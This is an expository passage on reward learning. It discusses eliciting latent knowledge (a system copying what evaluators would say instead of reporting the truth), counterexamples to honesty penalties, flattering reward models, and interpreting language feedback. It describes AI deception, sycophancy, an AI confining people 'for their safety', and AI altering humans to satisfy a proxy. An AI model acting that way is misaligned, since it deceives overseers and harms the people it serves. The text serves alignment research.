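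Suppose the cameras guard a diamond, and a thief steals it and hides the empty pedestal behind a screen that shows a picture of the diamond. Developers train the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using answers from people who watched the video. Two functions fit these answers. The honest one looks up the diamond in the system's model of the world and translates the result into words. The copying one uses the same model to predict what a person watching the video would answer. The two functions differ only when people judge wrongly, as they do when the screen fools them.

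Copying what people would say can be much simpler than answering honestly. If the system already predicts people's behaviour for other purposes, copying only requires finding its prediction of their answer, and the system can treat the question as a string of characters. Answering honestly requires translating between the system's internal concepts and human language. That translation could be long, because the system may have no single concept for "diamond" or "safe".

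In Christiano's illustration, the model of the world takes $N$ bits, perhaps a trillion. Copying adds 1,000 bits and honest translation adds 10,000, so a description-length prior favours copying by a factor of $2^{9000}$. Training questions that people answered correctly do not change this ratio, and each human mistake in the training data is further evidence for copying.

The argument is weakest on how much complexity the translation adds. A model that predicts people must already contain a lot of information about language, which an honest translator might reuse. Evan Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, considers this very plausible but describes two ways it could fail. The system might model people as collections of neurons, which would make the meaning of words hard to extract. Or its model of how people use language might include their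 misjudgements, in which case reusing it would reproduce them.

### Making honesty pay for itself

Christiano proposed changing the prior so that the bits used to specify honest translation reduce the number needed elsewhere. A system that includes both functions describes language twice, once in the translator and once in its model of people, because people also speak the language. If the translator is specified first, it can help specify the model of people.

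1. Choose both functions and about half of the world model, leaving out the facts about how people answer questions.
2. Choose the rest of the world model at random, on condition that the two functions agree on a set of questions that people answer correctly.

Most possible models of people would fail this condition because those people would not use words correctly. If only one in $2^{10{,}000}$ passes, the condition saves 10,000 bits. The total is then

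$$N+\underbrace{10{,}000}_{\text{honest}}+\underbrace{1{,}000}_{\text{copying}}-\underbrace{10{,}000}_{\text{saved}}=N+1{,}000,$$

the same as for copying alone. This only levels the odds. To favour the honest function, Christiano suggested adding some questions that people get wrong at first but that a more careful process, perhaps with AI help, gets right. Simple copying would fail on these. A system could still copy the careful process, so the plan also needs that process to be harder to describe than the simple one.

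Hubinger worked on the proposal with Christiano and found several ways a dishonest system could be simpler still. The calculation ignores the complexity of deciding what belongs in each stage, which may not be small. More seriously, a system can use the condition in step 2 for something other than honesty. For example, it could require that its world model predict one part of each training example from another. This could save most of the bits needed to describe the world, probably including language, so adding an honest translator would save little more.

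One repair is to check agreement on all possible questions instead of only those in the training data. But the check must then skip questions that people could not understand, so the simplest way to pass is to model people as understanding nothing, in which case the check never applies. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and considers it basically fatal to that version. He thinks checking only basic facts might avoid the problem, if someone can define these facts simply without referring to a model of people.

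The original proposal also seems not to help in another case Christiano described. Even for a system with no ready-made model of people, the easiest approach might be to generate the video a person would see and then work out what the person would conclude from it. Its answers would again be wrong whenever the video misled people. Christiano does not think human minds work as simply as this example assumes, and he is unsure whether honest translation would really be more complex.

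### Penalties from the contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to make a system report what it knows. It received 197 proposals and awarded \$274,000 in prizes, 32 of them main prizes. Its *ELK prize results* groups the entries by the counterexamples that defeat them. Many entries add a penalty or reward during training meant to favor honesty over copying.

| Proposed rule | How copying could survive |
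|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the system's internal state | Use the internal state as a random number to choose among answers a person would find plausible |
| Penalise anything that would help predict what people believe | Scramble the prediction of people so that nothing else can use it |
| Reward answers that help another AI with some task | Hide a code in answers about things people cannot check |
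| Require small changes in the internal state to cause only small changes in the answers | The state may consist of sentences, where adding "not" is a small change with a large effect |
| Penalise use of many parts of the internal state | What people will believe may depend on fewer parts than what is true |
| Train on a series of gradually more capable systems, keeping each update simple | A new system may represent the world in a new way, for which copying is the cheaper addition |

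The diamond example shows why the fourth rule is appealing. Suppose a thief puts up the screen faster with each attempt, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The world hardly differs between the last attempt the camera caught and the first it missed. An honest system would report a theft both times, while a copying system would change its answer. But the rule requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and nobody found one that works for every way a system might represent the world.

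All of these counterexamples assume that copying is much simpler and faster than honest translation, which is the point in doubt. They show how a rule could fail, but not that it usually would. The Alignment Research Center asked for a method that works in the worst case, and gave prizes to entries for which it could find a counterexample only by making further pessimistic assumptions. One entry compresses the system's internal state before the system answers, and it was unclear whether the counterexample to it could be computed in practice.

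### Does training copy the errors?

A simplicity bias might remove people's mistakes. If the mistakes are scattered, reproducing each one would take extra bits, so the simplest function that fits most of the feedback may be the intended one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this hope, and notes that networks tend to learn simple functions first and that a pretrained language model may already represent the intended behaviour. Some errors may still remain, as the paper also discusses, because a mistake with a simple cause, such as a chair that blocks the view, adds very little to the length of the function that copies it.

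In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested how strong models learn from flawed labels. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a weak model, about as capable as GPT-2, that stood in for the human evaluator. On language tasks, GPT-4 usually did better than the weak model, so it did not simply copy the errors. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, it closed only about a tenth of the gap between the weak model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. The researchers also warned that a model may copy human errors more easily than a weak model's errors, because models learn from so much human writing.

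These experiments measure how much correct information gets through flawed labels on questions with known answers. They do not directly test Christiano's case, in which a system has a detailed model of its evaluators and contains facts that no evaluator can check. The closest evidence is the flattery test, in which reward models that had scored the right answer highest switched to the user's wrong answer. A reward model can therefore score agreement with the user above a correct answer it can identify, but doing so does not require a detailed model of any person.

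### Programs with inhabitants

A stranger version of the problem affects Solomonoff's universal prior. Christiano argued in 2016 that some short programs simulate entire universes in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might work out that someone in another universe is using the prior to make important decisions. They could then make part of their universe match that person's data exactly until a false prediction would serve their aims. If simple laws of physics and a pointer to the right place take fewer bits than an honest description of the data, the prior would favour these beings' predictions. The main reply is that nobody could run such a program, because it would have to simulate a civilisation before making its first prediction. A prior that penalises running time heavily enough, or a network that must answer within seconds, would exclude it. This defence works much less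 well against copying an evaluator, because copying may be both shorter and faster than honest translation.

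## Why natural language is harder evidence than choices or numbers

An evaluator who picks the better of two answers gives no reason, so a reward model can learn to favour long or confident answers when the evaluator wanted correct ones. The natural remedy is to let people say what they want, but a machine has to interpret a sentence before using it as evidence, which requires assumptions that a choice does not.

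### A choice and a remark

A person teaching the coffee robot could pick the carpet route over the laptop route or say "watch the laptop", and a human helper would learn much the same thing from either. The robot can interpret the choice using the formula for noisily rational choice, because the designer has already supplied every part of the formula, but to interpret the remark it has to infer each part.

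| What the robot needs | The choice | The remark |
|---|---|---|
| The options | The two routes on show | Every sentence the person might have said, and silence |
| What each option stands for | The route itself | Whatever the person meant by the words |
| The features | Laptop and carpet, listed in advance | Something about the laptop, perhaps distance, perhaps not |
| The feedback model | The Bradley–Terry formula | A theory of how this person talks |

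If $u$ is the remark and $m$ is a possible meaning, the feedback model becomes

$$P(u\mid R)=\sum_m P(u\mid m)\,P(m\mid R).$$

The first factor is the probability that the speaker would use these words to convey the meaning $m$, and the second is the probability that someone with reward function $R$ would want to convey $m$. Both depend on the speaker and the situation, and the sum is over meanings that nobody has listed.

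Numbers are easier to interpret than words but harder than choices. A 4-star rating doesn't specify how good a route must be to earn the fourth star, but everyone agrees that 4 is more than 3. The phrases "fairly good" and "not bad," by contrast, have no agreed order.

### What the words mean

"Watch the laptop" could tell a robot carrying coffee to keep the drink away from the laptop, look at its screen, or guard it against thieves. People also leave out words that seem obvious to them. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) studied a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The robot was given instructions such as "Stay away", which leaves out the object, and "Table", which leaves out what to do about it.

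To work out what an ambiguous instruction meant, researchers showed GPT-5 the instruction, a demonstration, and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration goes well around the table, "Stay away" probably refers to the table. GPT-5's suggestions included the right reading 76 per cent of the time. A second model, GPT-4o, then marked which of the 19 numbers describing the scene mattered. When the instruction was ambiguous, 53 per cent of the numbers it marked were relevant, compared with 71 per cent after GPT-5's clarification. Even when the instruction was clear from the start, only 79 per cent were relevant.

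Once the robot knows to avoid the laptop, it still has to work out how far away to stay. The person may have 10 centimetres in mind, or 50, or no figure at all. Words for values are vaguer still. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that "minimize harm" might cover only physical injury, or also hurt feelings and damaged reputations. They put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A couple who had not heard about a deadly outbreak asked for the lobby, and GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their safety. When told that some time had passed, it decided that keeping them there risked doing more harm than good and let them out.

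An interpreter can also hide the vagueness. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a model that answered yes, without qualification, when asked whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping, but answered no under other prompts. In the formula above, this is like giving one meaning a probability of 1 when two were about equally likely. The posterior then becomes too concentrated, as it does when $\beta$ is too high.

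Even people who try to describe everything they want tend to leave out how much of one thing they would trade for another. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), Lin, Fried and colleagues gave people preferences about flights and asked them to convey these to a partner who couldn't see them and had to book the flight. One player wrote "i prefer delta if affordable and low layovers", which leaves open how many dollars Delta is worth. A few choices between a cheaper flight and a Delta flight would narrow this down.

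People never mention other requirements. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which people with a complete instruction in front of them had to pass it on through a chat window, and they passed on all of it only 34 per cent of the time. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested how language models handle such gaps, using 60 plausible requirements across three tasks. The models often guessed a missing requirement correctly, but inconsistently, and these guesses were more likely to get worse when a model was updated. Putting every requirement into one prompt did not solve the problem, because the models followed long, complicated instructions less well.

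Silence is hard to interpret for the same reason. Someone who says "watch the laptop" without mentioning the carpet may not care about the carpet, may have forgotten it, or may have thought it was too obvious to mention.

### Why the person said it

"Go left" may be good advice only because a chair is blocking the right-hand side today. A robot that takes it as a lasting preference will go left in every room. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues) distinguishes instructions, which pick out an action, from descriptions, which give information about the reward function. For example, a mushroom-picking guide might tell a visitor to take the spotted red mushroom or explain that spotted mushrooms are tasty. Unlike the instruction, the description also helps the visitor at later patches.

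Many remarks both state a choice and hint at the reason for it. Lin and colleagues consider a traveller who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also the expensive one. The choice alone could equally reflect a taste for expensive flights. The wording suggests that the airline mattered more, though the traveller may still prefer to pay less when other things are equal.

How a listener should read an instruction also depends on what the speaker and the listener both know, and on whether each knows that the other knows it. If the laptop's owner has just said they are expecting a video call, "watch the laptop" is a request to look at the screen. Most formal models of speakers assume that both sides already agree on what each word refers to. Sumers and colleagues say they make this assumption too, and add that a listener with the wrong model of the speaker will draw the wrong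 conclusions.

Current language models differ a great deal in how readily they infer what people only imply. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had six models judge customer support conversations against written rules. In 36 cases the customer mentioned the facts behind an exception only indirectly, as someone might explain a late return by saying that the ward had no post office. Depending on the model, 43 to 92 per cent of verdicts followed the literal reading. Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed it 78 per cent of the time when the rules were in Korean and 65 per cent when they were in English.

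Speakers have aims besides being accurate. "You might want to mind the laptop" is a firm order from a polite person but a passing thought from a blunt one. The laptop's owner may exaggerate the danger to it, while whoever has to clean the carpet may exaggerate the danger to the carpet. Exaggerating is often the best strategy for a speaker who cares only about what the listener does next. In the mushroom task, such a speaker would say that spots are worth 2 points when they are worth 1, because the higher value steers the listener more strongly. Sumers and colleagues found that participants regularly picked the true value instead. This is encouraging, but the participants were there to help and had no personal stake in the outcome.

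### The same misreading every time

An interpreter that misreads a phrase once will usually misread it the same way next time, so more remarks won't correct the error as they would if misreadings were random. The error behaves like the consistent errors of the person behind the chair, except that here the person may have made no mistake.

Suppose someone who minds only the laptop says "watch the laptop" on half of all trips. The robot also needs an estimate of how often someone who minds both the laptop and the carpet would say only that. If people list everything they mind, this person would usually mention the carpet too, and would say only "watch the laptop" on 5 per cent of trips. If people mention only the most urgent hazard, this person would say it on half of all trips. The simplicity prior from the earlier examples favours laptop-only over "both" by 4 to 1.

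| Times the person says "watch the laptop" | Odds for laptop-only if people list everything | Odds if people mention the most urgent hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 1 | 40 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 5 | 400,000 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

If the person minds both and the second theory is right, a robot that assumes the first theory becomes almost certain of something false, even though the person has told it nothing untrue. Under the second theory, the remarks don't change the prior odds, which is less informative but safe to rely on. The first column also counts five remarks as five separate pieces of evidence, although someone who repeats a phrase out of habit has supplied only one.

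Hwang and colleagues saw a similar effect. In one version of their method, the robot ignored every part of the scene that the language model had marked as irrelevant. This version did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, probably because the robot could not learn about parts that were wrongly marked. Another version penalised the reward model for responding to the marked parts but still let it use them. It stayed reliable because the demonstrations could outweigh a wrong mark.

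Interpreters can also be biased in the same direction across many different sentences. In a study by He and colleagues, five models judged whether answers complied with rules from an AI constitution. Some cases had opposite verdicts depending on whether the rule was deliberately read narrowly or broadly. In these cases, without instructions on how to read the rule, all five models' verdicts matched the broad reading more often on average, although most of the models read a few rules narrowly, including one against toxicity and racism. Someone who always means such rules narrowly would repeatedly find them read too broadly.

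### Short sentences and simple goals

The length of an English sentence is a poor measure of how simple the goal it states is. "Make people happy" has only 17 characters, or 136 bits at 8 bits each, because the listener already knows what people are, what happiness is, and which ways of producing it are unacceptable.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a chief executive who tells a powerful AI to maximise profits. Most humans would balance that instruction against rules such as not killing and not stealing. A machine without those rules will break them whenever it can avoid the legal costs. In 2001, Hibbard had proposed that an AI learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language and use it as a reward. He later accepted that such an AI might alter people to make them express more happiness.

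A fair measure has to count whatever turns the sentence into a reward function. If an interpreter $I$ reads the sentence $u$ and produces $R$, then

$$K(R)\;\le\;\ell(u)+\ell(I)+c,$$

where $\ell$ is length in bits and $c$ covers the few lines of code that connect them. With a language model of a billion parameters at 16 bits each, $\ell(I)$ is 16 billion bits, next to which the 136 bits of the sentence hardly register. This is only an upper limit, since most of the model has nothing to do with happiness and a shorter program might produce the same reward function.

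It is reasonable not to count the language model's length against any particular goal, since the robot needs the model anyway. If two sentences $u_1$ and $u_2$ share an interpreter, its length cancels and the prior odds of $u_1$ over $u_2$ are $2^{\ell(u_2)-\ell(u_1)}$. But the interpreter still determines which reward function each sentence describes, so its 16 billion bits now act as a choice of description language.

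How well a preference for short sentences works depends on how well the interpreter understands what people leave unstated. Adding "without altering their brains" to "make people happy" takes 30 more characters, counting the space, which lowers the prior probability by a factor of $2^{240}$. This penalty does no harm if the interpreter assumes the short sentence already includes the condition, but if the interpreter reads "happy" as "smiling", the prior strongly favours the version without the safeguard.

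Some researchers already search for short descriptions of this kind. In one method, a language model reads many comparisons between answers and proposes a list of principles that explains them, such as a preference for concise answers. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a list is not yet a rule for making decisions. It does not specify what to do when concision conflicts with correctness, so whatever applies the list has to decide.

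They tested how much this matters by applying the same lists of up to 30 principles in two ways. A language model either read the whole list and picked the better answer, or voted on each principle separately, with the majority deciding. The two methods agreed on 73 per cent of new comparisons, where chance agreement would be 50 per cent. Rewriting the principles to be clearer raised this to 78 per cent. Models also interpreted the same principle differently. When two models both marked a principle as applicable, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73 per cent of the time, while a model compared with itself agreed 81 per cent of the time.

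Clifford and colleagues also found that different search methods could produce lists with very different content that predicted the comparisons equally well. These English lists are therefore ambiguous in the same way as reward functions, and counting words is no better a way to resolve the ambiguity.

### Many readers, one text

Companies now train language models on long written rules, so researchers can measure how often readers of the same text disagree. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three models the full text of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, and had them judge whether 5,000 responses complied. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48 per cent of the responses as problematic, o3 36 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 37 per cent. Pairs of models agreed between 68 and 77 per cent of the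 time. Agreement among all three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the rules rather than carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response supplied one. o3 found nothing false in it and passed it. Claude 4 Sonnet marked it as breaking the rule on factual accuracy because it left out two well-established theories. The rule's wording leaves it unclear whether an omission can be inaccurate. The requests were designed to force a trade-off between two values, so everyday requests would probably cause less disagreement.

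He and colleagues used ordinary conversations instead, and tested 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution one at a time. For 20 of the rules, at least one of the five judge models dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, on universal equality and on desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85 per cent of them. Counting a single dissent as disagreement is a lenient standard, and the judges were open models that are now well behind the best.

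Newer models still have this problem. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, judge models from different companies scored 0.71 on the same kind of agreement scale when the rules were in English and 0.55 when they were in Korean. These scores rose to 0.78 and 0.64 when the judges wrote out their reasons first. Most of the models agreed with themselves more than with each other. When given an identical request three times, five of the six scored at least 0.85, and the sixth scored 0.74. Random variation therefore explains only part of the disagreement between judges, and asking the same judge again will not remove it.

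Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, turn such disagreement into a measure of ambiguity. They collect cases to which a rule might apply and ask a varied group of readers about each one. If the average verdict on a case is $\bar{x}$, from 0 for forbidden to 1 for permitted, the disagreement is

$$d=4\,\bar{x}\,(1-\bar{x}).$$

The value of $d$ is 0 when all readers agree and 1 when their verdicts split evenly. If nine readers in ten would permit the case, $d$ is 0.36. The measure averages $d$ over all the cases, so it depends on the readers and situations as well as the rule's wording.

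A score of 1 can arise in two ways. Half the readers may be sure that the rule permits something while the other half are sure that it does not, or every reader may be unsure. Dong and colleagues illustrate the second case with a ban on using AI for homework, applied to a student who uses AI to quiz herself. Research they cite found that extra context helps readers who are unsure, while discussion helps readers who disagree. They also cite a study in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement persisted however many judgements the researchers collected, because it came from different understandings of the sentences and not from noise, which more judgements would average out.

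Rewording a rule can make readers agree more about what it requires. In a study by He and colleagues, one model applied five rules under 12 different approaches to legal interpretation, and a second model then revised the wording. Small changes brought disagreement close to zero. For one rule, disagreement fell from 0.27 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the requirement that a response "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty was changed to a requirement that it not "promote or condone" them. But the two versions have different requirements, since a soup recipe satisfies the second and, read literally, breaks the first. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgements need not match what the rule's author intended.

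Agreement between similar readers is even weaker evidence. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) uses models from different companies to look for unclear passages, because models from one family share biases and may produce the same reading of a passage when other readers would reject it.

### What a sentence can do that choices cannot

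Despite these difficulties, one sentence can sometimes settle a question that no number of choices would. A thousand demonstrations in rooms without a carpet leave the prior odds between laptop-only and "both" unchanged, but "I don't want coffee on the carpet either" immediately shifts them toward "both". Sumers and colleagues note that speakers can refer to things that are not present, including rare dangers, such as a poisonous mushroom, that a learner should not have to discover by experience.

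One sentence can also cover many cases. If a house contains 20 kinds of object and the person may or may not mind coffee spilling on each, a robot needs at least 20 error-free yes-or-no answers to learn which ones matter. "Keep it away from anything that a spill would ruin" covers them all, as well as objects bought later, provided that the robot can predict what a spill would ruin. Hwang and colleagues measured a similar benefit in simulation. Their method used each instruction to decide which parts of the scene to ignore. A method that only gave the instruction to the reward model as an extra input needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well.

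A remark can even expose an error that choices would hide. The person behind the chair could answer many questions about routes without revealing that they can't see the laptop, but they might well mention the chair. Someone who says "I shouldn't have done that" tells us which behaviour they consider a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't infer this from behaviour alone.

Hibbard is much more pessimistic about words. He argues that no set of rules can adequately describe people's values, and that machines should learn those values statistically. He cites an experiment in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The researchers sometimes handed over the photograph the man had not chosen, and many of the men happily explained why they had preferred it. Hibbard adds that people hold conflicting values and that recent experience affects which ones they apply.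 He also compares the problem to translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language had overtaken programs built on linguists' rules.

This is a strong argument against treating a list of rules as a complete account of what someone wants, but a weaker one against treating sentences as evidence. A remark can be incomplete and partly wrong and still make some reward functions more probable than others. The photograph experiment also casts some doubt on choices as evidence, since men who failed to notice the switch may not have had much of a preference. Hibbard's own method would have an AI build models of people and ask each one, in ordinary language, to score possible futures from 0 to 1. The AI would still have to phrase the question so that the simulated people understood it as intended.

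The translation analogy no longer sets rules against statistical learning, because developers now use language models, which are statistical learners, to interpret written rules. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to want both. Judging whether an action is helpful means estimating what the other person is trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to doing it, and no single measurable feature captures that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suspect that people's decisions alone reveal too little about such concepts. Language models may approximate what the words mean, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider them, on their own, poor models of people.

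Courts have long dealt with vague words by building up decided cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) asks what a developer has told a model by telling it to be "just", and proposes adding human decisions on cases from many settings and cultures to the written principles. The coffee robot could use the same combination on a small scale. It would learn which object to ask about from "Watch the laptop", and how close it can go from the person's verdicts on routes that pass 10, 30 and 50 centimetres away.

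## Methods that infer rewards from language

A robot that learns from sentences like "watch the laptop" needs a feedback model for them. Researchers first wrote this model by hand, with a small vocabulary and an explicit theory of why people say what they say. Current methods use a large language model to interpret sentences, and use demonstrations or choices to correct its interpretation.

### From remarks to numbers

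In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) reduced each of a teacher's remarks to how positive it was and which features it was about. In their game, a learner steers a robot around a screen, collecting coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher can see these values, and after each round the teacher types whatever they like. The reward function has nine weights, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes.

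1. Split the teacher's message at the punctuation and score each piece with a standard sentiment program, on a scale from −30 to 30.
2. Decide what the piece is about. "Good job" is about what the learner just did, "Top left would have been better" is about another action, and "The light-blue squares are high valued" is about a feature.
3. List the features involved in a vector $\mathbf{f}$, scaled so that its entries sum to 1.
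4. Treat the sentiment $\zeta$ as a noisy measurement of $\mathbf{f}^\top w$, with a variance of $1/2$, and update the weights $w$ by Bayes' rule.

The prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on 0 with a variance of 25, which puts about 95 per cent of the probability between −10 and 10. Now take the remark about light-blue squares, which has a sentiment of 13. It concerns a single weight, so the new mean and variance are

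$$\frac{25}{25+0.5}\times 13\approx 12.7,\qquad \frac{25\times 0.5}{25+0.5}\approx 0.49.$$

One remark moves the estimate from 0 ± 5 to 12.7 ± 0.7, which removes nearly all the doubt and puts the value above the maximum of 10. Sumers and colleagues chose the noise level by trying a range of settings, so the ± 0.7 doesn't measure how precisely people's words track their values.

"I think Yellow is bad" has a sentiment of −16 and concerns three weights, each with a share of $1/3$. The estimates of all three drop to −15.1. Their average is then uncertain by only 0.7, but each weight is still uncertain by 4.1, because the remark does not distinguish yellow circles from yellow squares.

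Praise can be uninformative in this model. If the coffee robot avoids both the laptop and the carpet and hears "good job", it learns nothing, because both features are 0 on that route and the total is 0 whatever the weights are.

This is called the literal version. A pragmatic version adds two assumptions about what speakers leave out. It treats a neutral remark such as "pink circles" as praise, with a sentiment of 15. After each update, it also makes a second one, with a sentiment of −30, for all the features the teacher did not mention. If that second update applies to the sum of the eight other weights, each falls from 0 to about −3.7.

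The second guess works like a preference for sparse rewards, since it assumes only a few things are worth collecting. But it pushes the weights of unmentioned features below 0, rather than towards 0 as a penalty on large weights would, so the learner avoids whatever the teacher did not mention. Both guesses suit a game where teachers mostly point out good objects, but they could fail badly for the coffee robot. If the sentiment program rates "watch the laptop" as neutral, the first guess rewards the robot for flying towards the laptop.

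The researchers first recorded 104 pairs of people playing ten rounds each. They then had 148 other people each teach one of three artificial learners live. As a share of the highest possible score, the literal version averaged 34.7 per cent and the pragmatic version 42.8. Human learners scored 44.3, though they had the advantage of seeing their own scores. A small neural network, trained on the recorded games to predict the weights directly, scored 35.0. The pragmatic guesses helped most with descriptions. When the learners received only descriptions from the recorded games, the pragmatic version scored 58.2 and the literal one 40.6.

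### Prompting an action or describing a taste

Sentiment is a poor guide to a sentence like "I'd like the JetBlue flight", which asks for one flight and hints at a general taste. Lin and colleagues model a speaker who does some of each:

$$P(u\mid R,M)=\alpha\,P_{\text{action}}(u\mid R,M)+(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{reward}}(u\mid R).$$

Here $M$ is the set of flights on offer. The first term is the probability that someone with reward function $R$ would use the words $u$ to get the best flight in $M$. The second is the probability that they would use those words to describe $R$, regardless of which flights are on offer. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the speaker cares about the current booking.

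In the earlier example, the JetBlue flight is also the most expensive. Someone who likes JetBlue and someone who likes expensive flights would book the same flight, so the first term might be 0.5 for each. The second term might be 0.9 for the person who likes JetBlue and 0.1 for the person who likes expensive flights. With $\alpha=0.5$, the sentence has a probability of 0.7 if the speaker likes JetBlue and 0.3 if the speaker likes expensive flights. A listener who starts with even odds would then favor JetBlue by 7 to 3. A listener who considers only the action would stay at even odds, and one who considers only the description would go to 9 to 1.

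Lin and colleagues trained neural networks to supply the two terms, using most of the 813 games they had collected, and tested on the 91 games with the highest scores. Each hidden reward function had eight weights, drawn at random, so a uniform prior was correct. They measured how often the inferred reward function picked the best of three flights in 1,000 new sets. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

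| What the listener considers | Correct flight |
|---|---|
| Only the action | 52.8% |
| Only the description | 57.8% |
| Both, with $\alpha=0.5$ | 59.1% |

For comparison, knowing three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the rest would give 60.2 per cent. Descriptions were most useful in the first few remarks. Later, people tended to repeat their strongest preferences, while each new flight they asked for gave evidence about every feature. A listener that used the right term for each remark would have reached 62.9 per cent, so fixing $\alpha$ loses more than combining the terms gains over using descriptions alone.

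The uniform prior would be wrong for real travellers, who mostly prefer cheaper flights. Lin and colleagues leave a more natural prior to future work.

### How long the listener will be alone

How much a speaker cares about the present should depend on what happens next. In their later work on mushroom picking, Sumers and colleagues assume that a speaker wants the listener to collect as much reward as possible over $H$ choices, only the first of which the speaker can see. The value of a sentence $u$ is then

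$$U(u)=\frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}(u)+\Big(1-\frac{1}{H}\Big)\,U_{\text{future}}(u).$$

Suppose the instruction "take the spotted red one" is worth 2 points at this patch and 0.3 at an average later patch, while the description "spots are good" is worth 1.5 now and 1 later. With one choice, the instruction is worth more, at 2 points to 1.5. With two choices, the description has the higher average per choice, at 1.25 to 1.15, and with four the averages are 1.13 and 0.73.

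A listener can reverse this reasoning to infer the reward function. It assumes that the speaker is noisily rational, choosing better sentences more often, and works out which reward functions would have made this sentence a good choice. If the listener does not know $H$, it can infer that too. An instruction suggests that the speaker was thinking about the current patch, so the listener should generalise cautiously, whereas a description suggests that the speaker had later patches in mind.

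To test this, the researchers had people advise tourists who were visiting one, two or four patches. The 99 participants who remained after screening produced 2,772 sentences, all picked from menus. As the theory predicts, they favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for those visiting two or four. The table shows the average reward that different listeners would earn at future patches.

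| Listener | Average future reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the sentence literally | 0.79 |
| Assumes one choice | 0.83 |
| Assumes four choices | 0.91 |
| Knows the true number | 0.93 |
| Infers the number | 0.94 |

Inferring the number worked slightly better than knowing it, because participants did not follow the theory exactly. Most of the gain over the literal listener came from instructions, which the literal listener applies only when the named mushroom is available.

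Sumers and colleagues also used these inferences as a prior for learning by trial and error. Over 25 choices, a learner with no advice scored 12.14 points less than perfect play. A learner that had heard a single sentence and inferred the number of choices scored 9.55 points less.

### Marking what matters

All three of these models need a list of features and a way to match words to them. A language model can do the matching for almost any wording. Hwang and colleagues use one in Masked IRL, the method for the robot arm with the coffee mug. After clarifying any vague instruction, the language model marks each number that describes the scene as relevant ($m_j=1$) or irrelevant ($m_j=0$). A neural network $r(s\mid\ell)$, which gives the reward of state $s$ under instruction $\ell$, then learns from the demonstrations with an added penalty:

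$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}\mid\ell)-r(s\mid\ell)\,\big|.$$

Here $s^{(j)}$ is the same state with a random amount between 0 and 1 added to its $j$-th number. The penalty is large when changing an irrelevant number changes the reward.

It is easier to see what this assumes if the reward is a weighted sum. Adding $\varepsilon$ to the $j$-th number then changes the reward by $|w_j|\varepsilon$, which is $|w_j|/2$ on average, so the penalty for each state becomes

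$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j(1-m_j)\,|w_j|.$$

This is the Laplacian prior's penalty on absolute weights, applied only to the features the language model marked as irrelevant. The instruction therefore determines which weights start close to zero, but demonstrations can still move them.

The researchers trained one network on 40 simulated preferences and then adapted it to 30 new ones, with 10 demonstrations for each. It predicted which of two routes a person would prefer up to 15 per cent more accurately than a network that received the instruction only as an extra input. With vague instructions and unfamiliar preferences, clarification and masking together improved on the second network by 21.4 per cent.

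Clarifying vague instructions slightly reduced the share of relevant numbers that the model found, from 91 to 88 per cent. With instructions that were clear from the start, it found them all. Missing a relevant number is the more serious mistake, because the penalty then discourages the network from using something the person cares about.

Hwang and colleagues also collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, in which two experts acted out 50 preferences. The routes that scored best under the inferred rewards had 44.8 per cent less regret than those chosen using the simpler network. With perfect marks the reduction was 59.4 per cent, so errors in the marks reduced the benefit noticeably.

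### Carrying an intent to new objects

A reward function learned from demonstrations with laptops may give arbitrary values to a phone. *GIFT*, by Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), addresses this by using a language model, GPT-4o, to put the person's intent into words, so the person doesn't have to say anything. The model compares the demonstrations with default routes in the same scenes and describes the difference in general terms, such as "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics".

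When a new object appears, the model decides whether it plays the same part under that intent as an object from training. If so, the robot treats the new object as the old one, and otherwise as a distraction. In symbols, for a new route $\xi'$,

$$\tilde R(\xi')=R\big(f(\xi')\big),$$

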